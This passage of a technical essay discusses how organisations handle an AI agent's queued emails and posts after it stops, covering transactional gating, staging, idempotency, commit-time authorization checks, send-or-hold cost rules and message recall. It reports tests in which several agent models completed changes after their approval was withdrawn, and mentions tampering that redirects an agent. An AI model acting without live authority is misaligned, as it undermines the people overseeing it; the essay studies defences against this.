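| Bufferable | Local file write | Atomix stores it | Runs | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | Atomix holds the call | Runs | Atomix discards it |

An optional fourth class covers services, such as some payment systems, that detect a repeated request and don't act on it twice. Atomix handles these like reversible effects but needs no special compensating action.

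When an agent calls the email tool, Atomix returns a response saying that the message is queued, and the agent can continue its task. But if the agent treats "queued" as "sent", it might tell the hotel that its confirmation is on the way, and the transaction could then abort before the message is sent.

Committing takes several steps. Once every call in the transaction has returned, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agents) seals the transaction so that nothing can be added. Atomix then checks that no earlier work could still change anything the transaction relied on. It numbers pieces of work in order, and e(T) is the highest number in transaction T. Each resource r, such as a guest list, has a counter called a frontier. The orchestrator may raise the frontier to e only when every transaction that touches r and has a number below e has finished. If R(T) is the set of resources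 that T read or might change, T can commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

Suppose transaction 7 contains an invitation naming the venue, and another agent is changing the venue in transaction 5. The venue's frontier cannot reach 7 until transaction 5 finishes, so Atomix holds the invitation. If transaction 5 changes the venue, Atomix detects that transaction 7 read outdated information, aborts it and schedules a retry with the new venue. The association can also add its own check that can block the commit.

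On an abort, Atomix discards the held emails and runs the compensating actions in reverse order. It labels the result clean, leaked, unresolved or, if only some of the held messages went out, "partial-commit". Mohammadi and colleagues tested the labels by making compensating actions fail at random. With a 30% failure rate, Atomix labelled all 600 transactions correctly. With labelling turned off, it reported all 600 as clean, although 36 weren't.

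### The email test

To test the gate, Mohammadi and colleagues had workflows try to send email through a real mail connection when the transaction was going to abort. They used five causes of failure:

- a tool failed;
- the agent had tried several plans in parallel and dropped the one containing the email;
- information behind the email had changed;
- a final check vetoed the transaction;
- the work timed out.

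The table shows how many emails leaked, meaning they went out when they shouldn't have, in 100 trials of each. Checkpoint replay restores the workflow's saved state after a failure and runs it again.

| System | Tool failure | Dropped plan | Changed information | Veto | Timeout | Total of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
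| Atomix, email in the wrong class | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Checkpoint replay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A gate that blocked everything would also score zero, so the researchers ran 500 trials with emails that should have gone out. The systems delivered all of them.

In each cell, either every email leaked or none did, so the 80% leak rate for sagas means that they leaked every email under four of the five causes. It doesn't predict how often sagas would leak in practice, where some failures are much more common than others. The five causes don't include a person ordering the agent to halt. Atomix would presumably hold the email in that case too, but only if a developer had made the halt trigger an abort.

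Atomix leaked no emails because of gating, which other methods also use. Two older methods that hold an email until the work is confirmed also leaked none, after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool, about 50 lines for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the other method. Atomix needed about 17 lines per tool. In another test, the researchers set up try-confirm-cancel to protect only the database, and it leaked emails from dropped plans.

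### What the gate cannot do

Atomix controls only the calls that pass through its adapters, so an agent with a browser can bypass it as easily as an outbox. Atomix also relies on developers to describe each tool correctly. The 300 leaks in the table came from misclassifying the email tool, and the same kind of error caused 17 irreversible effects to leak in 200 trials of another test. Errors on the cautious side are safer, as when an adapter listed too many resources and Atomix ran more slowly but leaked nothing.

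Atomix also can't release several emails as a single unit. If one transaction held all 25 invitations and the provider failed permanently after sending the tenth, the other 15 people wouldn't get one. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which messages went out. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no program running above the tools can do better, because mail servers and most web services don't support joint commits.

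The gate doesn't check whether a message makes sense. In one test, Atomix on its own committed all 22 invalid actions, but it committed none when a suitable check was added. The gate can also hold back messages that should be sent. When the researchers stopped a frontier from advancing, all 200 transactions waited. An agent that hangs can cause the same delay until the orchestrator stops waiting for it, and for the hotel confirmation, being delayed past 16:00 is as bad as being deleted.

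How the agent's developers group its work into transactions also affects what an abort discards. If the hotel confirmation and the invitations were in the same transaction, aborting it would discard the confirmation too. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend transactions that cover one phase of an agent's work rather than a whole long task. For the conference, that would mean a separate transaction for the hotel, and arguably one for each invitation.

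### Staged effects in Cordon

Cordon holds back more actions than Atomix does. Atomix makes a refundable hotel booking immediately, which gives the agent a real confirmation but risks a cancellation fee. Cordon stages every outside action in its outbox until the task commits. Nothing needs cancelling if the agent stops before then, but the agent has to plan the conference without knowing whether the hotel will accept the booking.

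Before releasing a message, Atomix checks whether the related work has finished, whereas Cordon checks whether the whole chain of steps was permissible. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a chat message from the summary. Each step looks harmless on its own, but Cordon can trace the message back to the secret and block it.

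Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that led to a harmful action. An unprotected agent carried out the action in all 45. Safeguards modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around risks spread over several steps, the kind they designed Cordon to catch, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Staging did no visible harm on ordinary tasks, as the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

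After a crash, Cordon keeps waiting messages waiting and cancelled messages cancelled. If the crash happened while the agent was executing commands, Cordon requests a manual review because it can't determine how far they got. After a crash at 14:00, the 25 invitations would still be in the outbox at 15:00, and so would the hotel confirmation unless someone had approved it separately.

### When nobody knows whether the message went

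The conference's three invitations may be in flight because the worker called the mail provider for each one and gave up when no reply came. The request may never have arrived, the provider may have sent the email but its reply got lost, or the provider may be slow and about to send it. The worker gets the same timeout in each case, so it can't tell whether trying again is safe.

The key in the outbox entry, such as "invite-13", can make retrying safe. The worker attaches it to every attempt, and a provider that supports such idempotency keys doesn't send a second copy while it has the key stored. JetEmail, an email delivery company, stores keys for 24 hours, so retrying Tuesday's invitation on Thursday could produce a duplicate.

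JetEmail also rejects a request that reuses a key with different text. Language models rarely write the same email twice, so a restarted agent might rewrite invitation 13. If it reused the key, JetEmail would refuse the request, which would at least show that the first attempt arrived. If it made up a new key, JetEmail would treat the email as a new message and send it. The worker should therefore retry with the stored text and key from the outbox, without involving the model.

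Mohammadi and colleagues simulated lost replies by letting a tool act and then reporting an error to the agent. They did this on 10% of calls in 30 τ-bench tasks, using GPT-4.1. The agent finished 63% of tasks cleanly with Atomix, 57% with checkpoint replay and 30% with no protection. With so few tasks, the difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay means little. In a synthetic test in which 30% of calls arrived twice, the clean finish rate was 100% with Atomix, 17% with saga compensation and 12% with no protection.

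If the provider has no idempotency keys, or no longer stores them, the association can check the message's delivery status. JMAP servers that track delivery report "queued", "yes", "no" or "unknown" for each recipient. Under the standard, passing a message to another server doesn't show that it reached the mailbox. A missing record doesn't prove that the message was never sent, since a server may delete its record after sending, and a slow request might arrive just after the query. The association could resend any of the three invitations marked "no" and close the entry for any marked "yes". If the status is "unknown", the entry should stay open until a person has checked, perhaps by phoning the invitee.

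### Work handed to other agents

The conference agent might also have asked a second agent to book the speakers' travel. The second agent can keep writing to airlines after the first one stops, and it may have an outbox that the association can't see.

Two common protocols let an agent ask to cancel such work, but neither guarantees cancellation. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to give each other tasks, has a cancel request. Under its specification, the other agent will try to cancel but may not succeed, for instance because it has already finished. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has a cancellation notice. In the November 2025 version, the tool's server may ignore the notice if it has finished the work or can't interrupt it. The server doesn't reply to the notice, so the agent can't tell whether the cancellation worked. The specification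 also advises the agent to disregard any result that arrives after it has cancelled. This is poor advice for an email tool, because a late result may be the only evidence that the message went out. The agent's software should at least log that result.

Temporal, a platform that runs long tasks and resumes them after crashes, lets developers set a "parent close policy" for each child task, which determines what happens to the child when its parent ends. According to Temporal's documentation, the default is to terminate the child immediately. The developer can instead request cancellation, which gives the child time to clean up, or abandon the child, which lets it keep running. Requesting cancellation seems best for the travel agent, since it could finish recording a booking before it stopped. Abandoning would suit a child whose only job was to send the hotel confirmation. Even termination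 may not interrupt a call to a mail provider that is already under way.

On Linux, child processes normally keep running when the process that started them dies, so the whole group of processes has to be stopped.

Most systems give a program time to finish before forcing it to quit. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, waits 30 seconds by default, and Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, waits 10. The sending worker should use that time to stop claiming messages, finish or log the one it is sending, and save its status. Many workers are instead built to empty their queue before shutting down, so that no work is lost. After the 14:00 stop order, such a worker would send as many of the 25 invitations as it could in 30 seconds.

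## Holding, sending or discarding each queued message

With the outbox frozen at 14:00, the association has 27 messages waiting: 25 invitations, the speaker post and the hotel confirmation. The association can keep holding each message, send it or discard it. The software needs a default because an agent can stop at night, when nobody is there to choose.

### The case for each default

A person can still send or discard a held message, but can't take back an invitation once it has been sent. Holding also guards against sending messages that are out of date or that the association no longer authorises. If a speaker dropped out at 13:30, the post is wrong, and publishing it an hour late would have done very little harm.

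Sending a queued message gets information to the people who need it on time. The fact that an agent stopped is often no reason to doubt the messages it had already finished. If the agent ran out of budget at 14:00, the room numbers it wrote down at 13:40 are as accurate as they were then. Holding every message would lose the rooms because of a budget limit the hotel doesn't know about.

Discarding queued messages prevents an agent from sending them when they are no longer relevant. OpenClaw discards old incoming texts for the same reason. When Apple's messaging service recovers from a fault, it can deliver a burst of old messages at once, and an agent that answered them all would be replying to conversations that had ended hours before. OpenClaw's *iMessage message behavior* explains that the program suppresses any live message that arrives more than about 15 minutes after its sender wrote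 it. If OpenClaw was down, it accepts messages up to about two hours old. It logs the messages it suppresses so that a person can find out what the agent never saw.

### What agent products do on a pause or stop

Product documentation uses the word "queue" both for instructions waiting for the agent and for messages waiting to be sent. A product that handles queued instructions safely may not handle queued messages safely, because the messages can still reach people while the agent is stopped, when the instructions do nothing.

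The website builder B12 queues instructions for its AI agent. DG writes in *Managing the AI Agent task queue* that stopping the current task leaves later requests in place. Pausing the queue lets the agent finish its current task first, and running out of credits pauses the queue automatically. The queue is stored on one device, so a colleague at another computer can't see what is waiting.

OpenClaw runs queued instructions after a restart only if the person who gave them still has the necessary permission. If not, the instruction ends and the sender can see why, according to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*. An operator who stops work on purpose can also set a token that prevents it from resuming. Outbound messages the agent has already produced keep their place in the delivery queue. An earlier version of *Restart recovery* says that pending deliveries "drain or retry after restart", a default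 that would release the conference's whole outbox.

Hermes Agent, an agent program from Nous Research, lets the user decide what to do with an instruction that a restart interrupted. According to Nous Research's *Gateway internals*, the desktop version labels the instruction "Turn lost during restart" and offers a discard button. The text stays in the conversation so that the user can send it again.

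Other products hold the outgoing messages themselves. Han AI, a business assistant, suspends outbound email and scheduled jobs during a pause and tells the user what it would have done. When the user resumes it, it summarises the held items so the user can choose which should still happen, as Han AI's *Pausing* explains. The user can also pause just one kind of action. Coworker, another business assistant, turns each email into a draft that a person executes, edits or dismisses, unless the user has told it to act without review. *Reviewing your Action Queue* notes that dismissed drafts stay in the history. This is sensible because a user who dismisses the wrong message can recover the wording. Coworker also has an "Execute All" button, which makes it easy to release a backlog without reading it.

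### Authority comes before cost

Weighing the drawbacks of a message is pointless if the association has not authorised it. But a message that had approval when the agent wrote it can lose that approval while it waits.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release, after which the owner withdraws the only approval. The software files have not changed, so a check for changed files passes and the release goes ahead. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, which means checking authority at the commit point instead of relying on an approval the agent saw earlier. Five things must be true at that moment. For the hotel confirmation, they would be:

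- **Grant:** someone entitled to approve the message has done so, the approval covers this exact message, and nobody has withdrawn it.
- **Premises:** the facts behind the approval still hold, such as the list of who needs a room.
- **Dependencies:** any step that had to come first is complete, such as a second signature.
- **Binding:** the recipient and text are the ones the approval covers.
- **Eligibility:** nobody has cancelled or replaced the piece of work that produced the message.

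A complete set of these is a justification. If C is the set of justifications available for a message, the system may send it only when

at least one J in C has a live grant, current premises, ready dependencies, an exact binding and an eligible path.

All five have to come from the same justification. Suppose the committee approves an invitation naming the town hall. The venue then moves to the museum, and the committee approves an invitation for the new venue but later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still live, but it assumed the town hall. An agent that checked separately for "a live approval" and "an approval that assumes the current venue" would find both and send the invitation, although no live approval covers the museum version. If a second committee member had approved the museum version and not withdrawn, that approval would be enough on its own.

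Which approvals remain valid depends on why the agent stopped. A crash does not withdraw any of them. If the association revokes the agent's authority, the hotel confirmation loses its approval, because it depended on the agent's standing permission to confirm rooms. The invitations may still be authorised, because the committee approved them directly. The hotel confirmation, which is the most urgent message, may therefore be the only one that needs a new approval, and somebody has to give it before 16:00. The association should also decide in advance whether an order to halt cancels the agent's queued work, because the eligibility check depends on that decision.

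Some approval requests may still be open when the agent stops. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers design decisions in the software that runs agents, requires a stop to withdraw all of them. Otherwise a committee member who taps "Allow" at 14:20 on a request sent to their phone at 13:50 will set off a step that the stop should have prevented. The paper also describes software that, when a stop closes a request, reports it to the model as "denied, do not retry". An agent restarted after such a report could drop the hotel confirmation for good, although nobody had refused it.

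### How the check works

In Santos-Grueiro's system, a program called CommitGate checks for a complete justification. The service that carries out the action then checks authority again in the same indivisible step as the action, because someone may withdraw the approval after the first check.

An outside mail provider won't look up the association's approvals, so the last place to check them is the association's own outbox. If the approvals are in the same database as the outbox, the sending worker can check them in the operation that changes a message from "waiting" to "sending".

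If another service keeps the approvals, it can issue a reservation, which permits one exact action, once, before a set time. The action can then go ahead without a second call to the approval service. However, a reservation remains usable until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval behind it, so its time limit should be short. CommitGate itself added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

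The premises of each approval need careful wording. In one test, five models each grouped two changes that a person had approved for the same version of a record. The first change created a new version, so the protected system refused the second. The same could happen to the conference invitations if each approval assumed that the whole guest list was unchanged and sending an invitation updated the list. The first invitation would go out and the other 24 would fail. Making each approval depend only on the invitee's own entry avoids this.

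### How often approvals fail

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, for three agent products: OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command with different arguments. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. In one of those five, which is close to the conference's situation, OpenClaw ran a queued action even though the operator had tightened the policy after it was queued. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that these failures happen in real products but not how common they are.

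Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice on their own that they have lost an approval. Five models were given 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a record, with instructions that allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The agent then received either no signal, a plain notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authority when nothing stopped it.

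| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Checked status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

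Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused many of the runs.

The agents were less careless than the first column suggests. In 22 of the 36 silent cases, nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task did so without authority. In the other 14, rereading the data would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight and Sonnet nine. The notices worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen did poorly mainly because, in 12 of its 15 failures, it requested the change at the same time as the preparation, before a notice could arrive. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in almost every run. Sonnet used it in a third of its runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 30 to 22.

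A notice can't help with a message in an outbox, because no model will reread the message before it is sent. Tests with LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, covered a similar case. A model requested a change, the facts changed, a person's approval arrived, and LangChain carried out the request without rereading anything. All 28 such requests went through without authority, but the system refused all of them when the check was in place.

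In a coding test, agents using OpenHands, a toolkit for software agents, fixed two old bugs, tested the fixes and published them. Permission to publish to the live site was withdrawn after the agent had read that permission. A service that checked only whether the code had changed accepted all 12 publications by GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet. The code passed its tests every time, so nothing in the work itself would have alerted anyone to the withdrawn permission.

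With the authority check, none of another 12 attempts reached the live site. In 11, the agent published to a staging site for which it had separate approval, and in the other it stopped. The instructions named staging as the fallback, so this is evidence that agents follow a fallback they are given, but not that they would think of one themselves. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing.

Even a system that holds messages properly can fail to notice that an approval is no longer valid. Santos-Grueiro added approvals to Atomix, which releases an action once the related work has finished. In a test without an authority check, Atomix released all ten actions, including six that had no valid approval. With the check, it released the four authorised actions and refused the other six.

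### Limits of the authority check

The protected systems made no unauthorised changes in these tests, but this was almost guaranteed because the gate and the scoring applied the same rule. The result confirms that the mechanism works as designed, not that an organisation would write the right policy. If nobody lists "every speaker is still coming" as a premise of the post, the post will still pass the check after a speaker drops out. The study's tasks were also synthetic, and each ran only once per condition.

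Like Atomix, the check covers only actions that pass through it, and it relies on other services to report approvals accurately. It also doesn't determine which authorised actions to take or ensure that any of them happens. The hotel confirmation, the invitations and the post could all pass the check, and the association would still have to decide which to send.

### A rule for authorised messages

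Sending risks a mistake, and holding risks a delay. For one message, let:

- p be the chance that it is still right
- L be the harm if it goes out and is wrong, including harm to the people who receive it
- D be the loss if it is right but goes out late because someone reviewed it first
- c be the cost of the review

Sending at once costs (1 − p)L on average. Suppose for now that review catches every error. Holding then costs c whatever the reviewer finds, and D as well if the message turns out to have been right, which makes pD + c on average. The association should send without review when

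(1 − p)L < pD + c.

The figures below are invented.

| Message | p | L | D | c | Average cost of sending | Average cost of holding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel confirmation | 0.95 | €300 | €4,000 | €10 | €15 | €3,810 | Send |
| Speaker post | 0.8 | €5,000 | €50 | €10 | €1,000 | €50 | Hold |

Nobody will know p exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. The same rule can be written as p > (L − c)/(L + D), which gives a threshold of about 7% for the hotel confirmation and 99% for the post, so the association could be badly wrong about p and still make the right choice. L and D are easier to get wrong, because an organisation tends to count its own losses and forget the recipient's. For example, if the room numbers are wrong, the hotel may turn away other guests needlessly.

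The €4,000 applies only if a review would finish after 16:00. If a member of staff can read the confirmation at 14:05, the delay costs nothing and holding costs only the €10 review, which is less than the €15 average cost of sending. It would be best to ask for a review immediately and have the software send the message at 15:45 if nobody has answered.

Reviewing similar messages together can also make holding them better than sending them. Suppose that for each invitation p is 0.9, L is €20 and D is €1. Sending one costs €2 on average. Holding it costs €10.90 if someone reviews it separately, so under the rule the agent should send it. But all 25 invitations share the same text, so one €10 review can cover them all at €0.40 each. Holding an invitation then costs €1.30, which is less than sending it.

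If V is the loss when a correct message never goes out, the expected loss from discarding it is pV. Discarding is the best choice when pV is less than the expected loss from either sending or holding. For an invitation, V is close to zero after the last day for replies, because even a correct invitation is useless by then.

### When the agent may be at fault

A suspected fault lowers p for every queued message. If the agent stopped because it had been confusing two spreadsheets, p might fall to 0.5 for all of them. Sending the hotel confirmation would then cost €150 on average and holding it past 16:00 would cost €2,010, so it should still go out if nobody can review it. The lower p also strengthens the case for holding the post.

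The rule applies to one message at a time, so it doesn't account for the chance that all 25 invitations are wrong together. One wrong invitation requires an apology, but 25 may require the association to announce a correction. That is a reason to hold a whole batch after a suspected fault, even when the figures for a single message are close.

Tampering is different because it raises L. If an outsider has been feeding the agent instructions, the confirmation might send guests' personal details to someone other than the hotel. With L at €100,000 and p still at 0.95, sending costs €5,000 on average and holding costs €3,810, so the association should hold the message and risk losing the rooms. Meanwhile, a staff member could phone the hotel on a number from an independent source.

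### When review fails

Reviewers miss things. If q is the chance that a review catches an error, holding also costs (1 − p)(1 − q)L for the errors that get through, and the condition for sending becomes

q(1 − p)L < pD + c.

For the speaker post, this favours review if the reviewer catches more than one error in 20. A reviewer who catches fewer isn't worth waiting for, but the post still has a one in five chance of being wrong, so discarding it may be better than sending it or holding it for review.

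A reviewer can't catch an error that the approval screen doesn't show. Two of the advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, one for OpenClaw and one for Cursor, concern approval screens that left out part of the command. An email approval screen would have the same defect if it showed the text but not the attachment or the blind-copied recipients. A button that approves everything at once can also reduce the reviewer's chance of catching an error to zero.

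If nobody reviews a held message, it is effectively discarded, though a later restart may still send it. Each hold therefore needs a named owner, an expiry time and a rule for what happens if the owner doesn't respond.

HubSpot's prospecting agent, which writes sales emails, assigns each held email to a person. HubSpot's *Set up and use the prospecting agent* explains that if the user has chosen to review emails before they are sent, the person whose name is on the email gets a notification when a draft is ready. That person can also get a daily summary at 9 am. This is reasonable for sales emails, but a summary on Wednesday morning would be 17 hours too late for the hotel. Alerts should depend on when the message expires, and an urgent one should go to a second person if the first doesn't answer.

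A hold without an expiry can last indefinitely. In the marketing tool described in *How to Pause or Cancel a Scheduled Email Campaign*, a paused campaign stays paused until someone resumes or cancels it. If it is resumed after its original send time, it goes out immediately, so a person tidying up old campaigns could send last month's announcement by resuming it.

*Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes stricter rules for messages that wait while the receiving agent is offline. Each message would have a time limit. When the agent came back, its software would have to recheck the message's authenticity and expiry using the current time, and it could not make a payment or take another irreversible step merely because a message had come out of the queue. The draft is one person's proposal, not a standard, but all three rules would also suit an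 outbox. The suggested default limit of seven days would be unsuitable, at least for the hotel.

The rule for an unanswered hold follows from the same costs. With no reviewer, the choice is between sending and discarding, and sending is better when (1 − p)L < pV. If losing the rooms costs €4,000, the hotel confirmation compares €15 with €3,800, so it should go. If the publicity from the post is worth €300, the comparison is €1,000 against €240, so the software should discard it. The conference's holds might look like this:

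| Message | Owner | Review by | If nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel confirmation | Staff member on duty, by phone | Tuesday 15:45 | Send it if it is still authorised |
| Speaker post | Press officer | Wednesday noon | Discard it and keep the text |
| 25 invitations | Chair of the organising committee | A week before the last day for replies | Discard them and tell the chair |

### Releasing an old queue

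On Valentine's Day 2019, a server at Syniverse, a company that relays texts between mobile networks, stopped working with messages still waiting on it. Nine months later the company fixed the server, which then delivered the messages, according to *The Secret Life of a Text Message* in the *Columbia Law Review*. People across the United States woke up to texts that made no sense. Syniverse said that 168,149 undelivered texts had been "inadvertently sent" during maintenance.

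In *all major US carriers received text messages overnight* (2019), a thread on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers, one member asked how a company could inadvertently send messages that were supposed to be sent. The objection fails because p, the probability that a message is still right, falls with time. For a text about that evening's dinner, it is close to zero by the next morning. The senders had authorised delivery in February, and nobody asked them again before the messages went out in November.

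Suppose the server running the conference's outbox crashes at 14:00 on Tuesday and someone restarts it on Thursday. If the worker resumes sending, the hotel receives a confirmation for rooms it has already released and may take it for a new booking. The invitations also go out, even if the association has since cancelled the conference. After a restart, the outbox should therefore stay on hold until the software has rechecked each message's authority and expiry.

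Restoring a backup is riskier still, because an old copy of the database may list messages as waiting that have since been sent. OpenClaw avoids this by removing every delivery-queue entry from its database snapshots, according to OpenClaw's *Delivery failures*. This also removes unsent messages from the restored copy, so someone would have to find them by comparing the commitment record with the sent mail. OpenClaw also keeps failed deliveries separate from the live queue. A person can resubmit an outbound message only if the record shows that the failure came before anything was sent and the full content is still there.

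### Defaults by message and cause of stop

These defaults assume that the message has not expired. "Send" also assumes that it passes the authority check at the moment of sending.

| Message | Agent gave up or ran out of budget | Agent crashed | Suspected fault | Authority withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that someone needs by a deadline | Send | Send the stored text | Ask for urgent review; send just before the deadline if nobody answers, unless someone may have tampered with the agent | Ask someone with authority to approve it before the deadline |
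| Batch of invitations | Hold until someone confirms that the event is going ahead | Hold for one review of the whole batch | Hold, and check each recipient as well as the text | Hold until the committee confirms its approval |
| Public post | Hold | Hold | Hold; discard if nobody reviews it | Hold; discard if nobody approves it |
| New offer or payment | Hold | Hold, and check that an earlier attempt did not go through | Discard, and have a person write a new one if needed | Discard |
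| Reminder of an event that has passed | Discard | Discard | Discard | Discard |

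## What can be recalled after sending

Suppose the invitations give the town hall as the venue, but the conference has since moved to the museum. Twelve invitations have reached their recipients and three are in transit, so the association can no longer withhold these 15. It can only try to recall them, which means removing or replacing them after they have been sent. If the venue had not changed, the association would have no reason to try, because messages do not become wrong when the agent that sent them stops.

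### Why ordinary email has no recall

The email standard RFC 5321, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), requires a server that has received a whole message and replied "250 OK" to either deliver the message or report that it could not. If the server passes the message to another server, that server takes over this responsibility once it has accepted the message in the same way.

SMTP has no command for taking a message back. A sender can abandon a message partway through transmission with a reset command, but this has no effect on a message the server has already acknowledged. Closing the connection doesn't help either, since the server cancels only unfinished transfers.

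Under these rules, a sending server should generally keep trying for at least four or five days if the recipient's server is down. Any of the three in-flight invitations that was handed over on Tuesday could therefore arrive on Saturday or Sunday, possibly after a correction sent on Wednesday.

If delivery fails, the failure notice goes to the return address on the message, so somebody has to keep reading that mailbox after the agent stops. The lack of a notice doesn't prove delivery, because some servers silently discard mail they classify as junk, a practice Klensin calls "extremely dangerous".

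### How recall works in Exchange

Outlook can offer a recall button because Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, controls the recipients' mailboxes as well as the sender's. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* describes the process:

1. The sender opens a sent message in Outlook and chooses to delete it, or to delete it and send a replacement.
2. Outlook sends a special recall message to the recipients.
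3. Exchange intercepts the recall message and tries to delete the original permanently from each mailbox. If it can't do so at once, it keeps trying for up to 24 hours.
4. The sender receives a link to a report that gives the result for each recipient.
5. If the sender chose to send a replacement, it arrives as an ordinary new email.

By default, Exchange also deletes messages that the recipient has already read, though an administrator can turn this off. It can recall copies that a recipient's mailbox forwarded automatically within the organisation. Copies that the recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule remain, as do copies in a mailbox under a litigation hold, which preserves the mailbox's contents for legal proceedings.

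For years, Outlook recall worked only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message* rules out Gmail and Hotmail addresses. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced an extension to other organisations that use Microsoft 365, planned to roll out from mid-August to early September 2026. The extension is off by default, and a recall between organisations fails unless the recipient's administrator has listed the sender's organisation as trusted. Few of the conference's invitees are likely to work somewhere that has listed a professional association.

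A table in *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives an average success rate of 40% for the old version of Microsoft's recall feature and more than 90% for the new one. The post's text puts the old rate at about 50% and calls the new version more than twice as effective, which would put the new rate above 100%, so the 40% figure is more plausible. The comparison comes from use by Microsoft's own employees, whose colleagues' mailboxes are presumably nearly all in Exchange Online. Success means that Exchange deleted the message, even if the recipient had already read it. Some of the improvement comes from deleting read messages, which the old version couldn't do.

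Software that checks whether a recall worked can easily get the result wrong. Exchange drops the recall message after processing it, so the administrator's message log shows the status "Failed" even when the recall succeeded. The true result is in a separate detail field. If the agent used a shared mailbox, such as an events address, staff can recall its messages but can't open the recall report, so an administrator would have to check the log.

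### Limits on other channels

A chat service that controls the app at both ends can also change or remove delivered messages. The table's limits for Slack come from Slack's *Edit or delete messages*, those for Teams from Microsoft, and those for editing in iMessage from Apple's *How to edit messages on your iPhone*. The limits for editing in RCS, a newer replacement for SMS, come from Google's *Update a sent message*. The WhatsApp limits come from Which?, a consumer group, and the details of unsending an iMessage from Apple World Today, a news site. The RCS deletion limit comes from an Android Authority report published before Google released the feature.

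A screenshot or a notification that displayed the text can preserve a message on any channel. The last column lists other copies. Details marked "Unconfirmed" need checking with the service before anyone relies on them.

| Channel | Time limit | Who can delete or edit | What the recipient still sees | Other copies that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to an outside organisation | No general recall | Nobody on the sending side | The original | All copies |
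| Exchange Online, same or trusted organisation | 365 days by default | Sender can delete | Nothing by default; a notice if the administrator has enabled it | Manual forwards, inbox-rule forwards, mailboxes on legal hold |
| Slack | Workspace can limit edits; deletion limit unconfirmed | Author, if permitted; owners and admins can also delete | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Teams | No limit stated | Author, unless an administrator blocks it | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
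| WhatsApp | 2 days to delete, 15 minutes to edit (official limits unconfirmed) | Author; group admins can also delete | "This message was deleted" | Downloads and backups |
| iMessage | 2 minutes to unsend; 15 minutes to edit, up to five times | Author | A note about the unsent message, or an "Edited" label that opens earlier versions | The original on devices with iOS 15.6 or earlier |
| SMS | No recall from Apple's app; others unconfirmed | Nobody, from Apple's app | The original | All copies |
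| RCS in Google Messages | 15 minutes to edit; 15 minutes to delete (unconfirmed) | Author | An "Edited" label, or a second message marked "*" if the phone lacks editing | The original on older software |
| Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Google's help page is unclear about whether Android users can edit an SMS after sending it. Its introduction includes SMS among the messages a user can edit, but its list of places where editing works contains only RCS conversations. Treating every SMS as permanent would be safest.

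The shortest time limits on recalling messages rarely help after an agent stops, because they usually expire before anyone notices. If the agent sent an iMessage at 13:59 and a member of staff noticed the stop at 14:05, the two-minute limit for unsending it would have passed. Only someone with access to the agent's account could still edit the message, and only until 14:14. In Slack, a workspace owner could delete the agent's messages even after the association had closed the agent's Slack account.

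### What deletion doesn't undo

Removing a message does not undo what people did after reading it. Vanlightly notes that once the wrong person has read an email, it "can't be unread". Suppose eight of the twelve invitees have read their invitations and one has booked a hotel beside the town hall. Even if the association could delete all twelve emails, those eight would still think the conference was at the town hall, and the hotel booking would still stand. They would also have lost the email they might have used to check the date.

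Some recipients have software that reads their mail. An assistant that put "town hall" in an invitee's calendar on Tuesday won't necessarily change the entry when the email disappears. *Always-On Agents*, a survey, warns of the same problem in agents' own memories, where a deleted record can survive in summaries derived from it. A correction gives the assistant something new to read, but that may not be enough. The survey also describes old summaries that override newer evidence because the agent's search is more likely to retrieve them.

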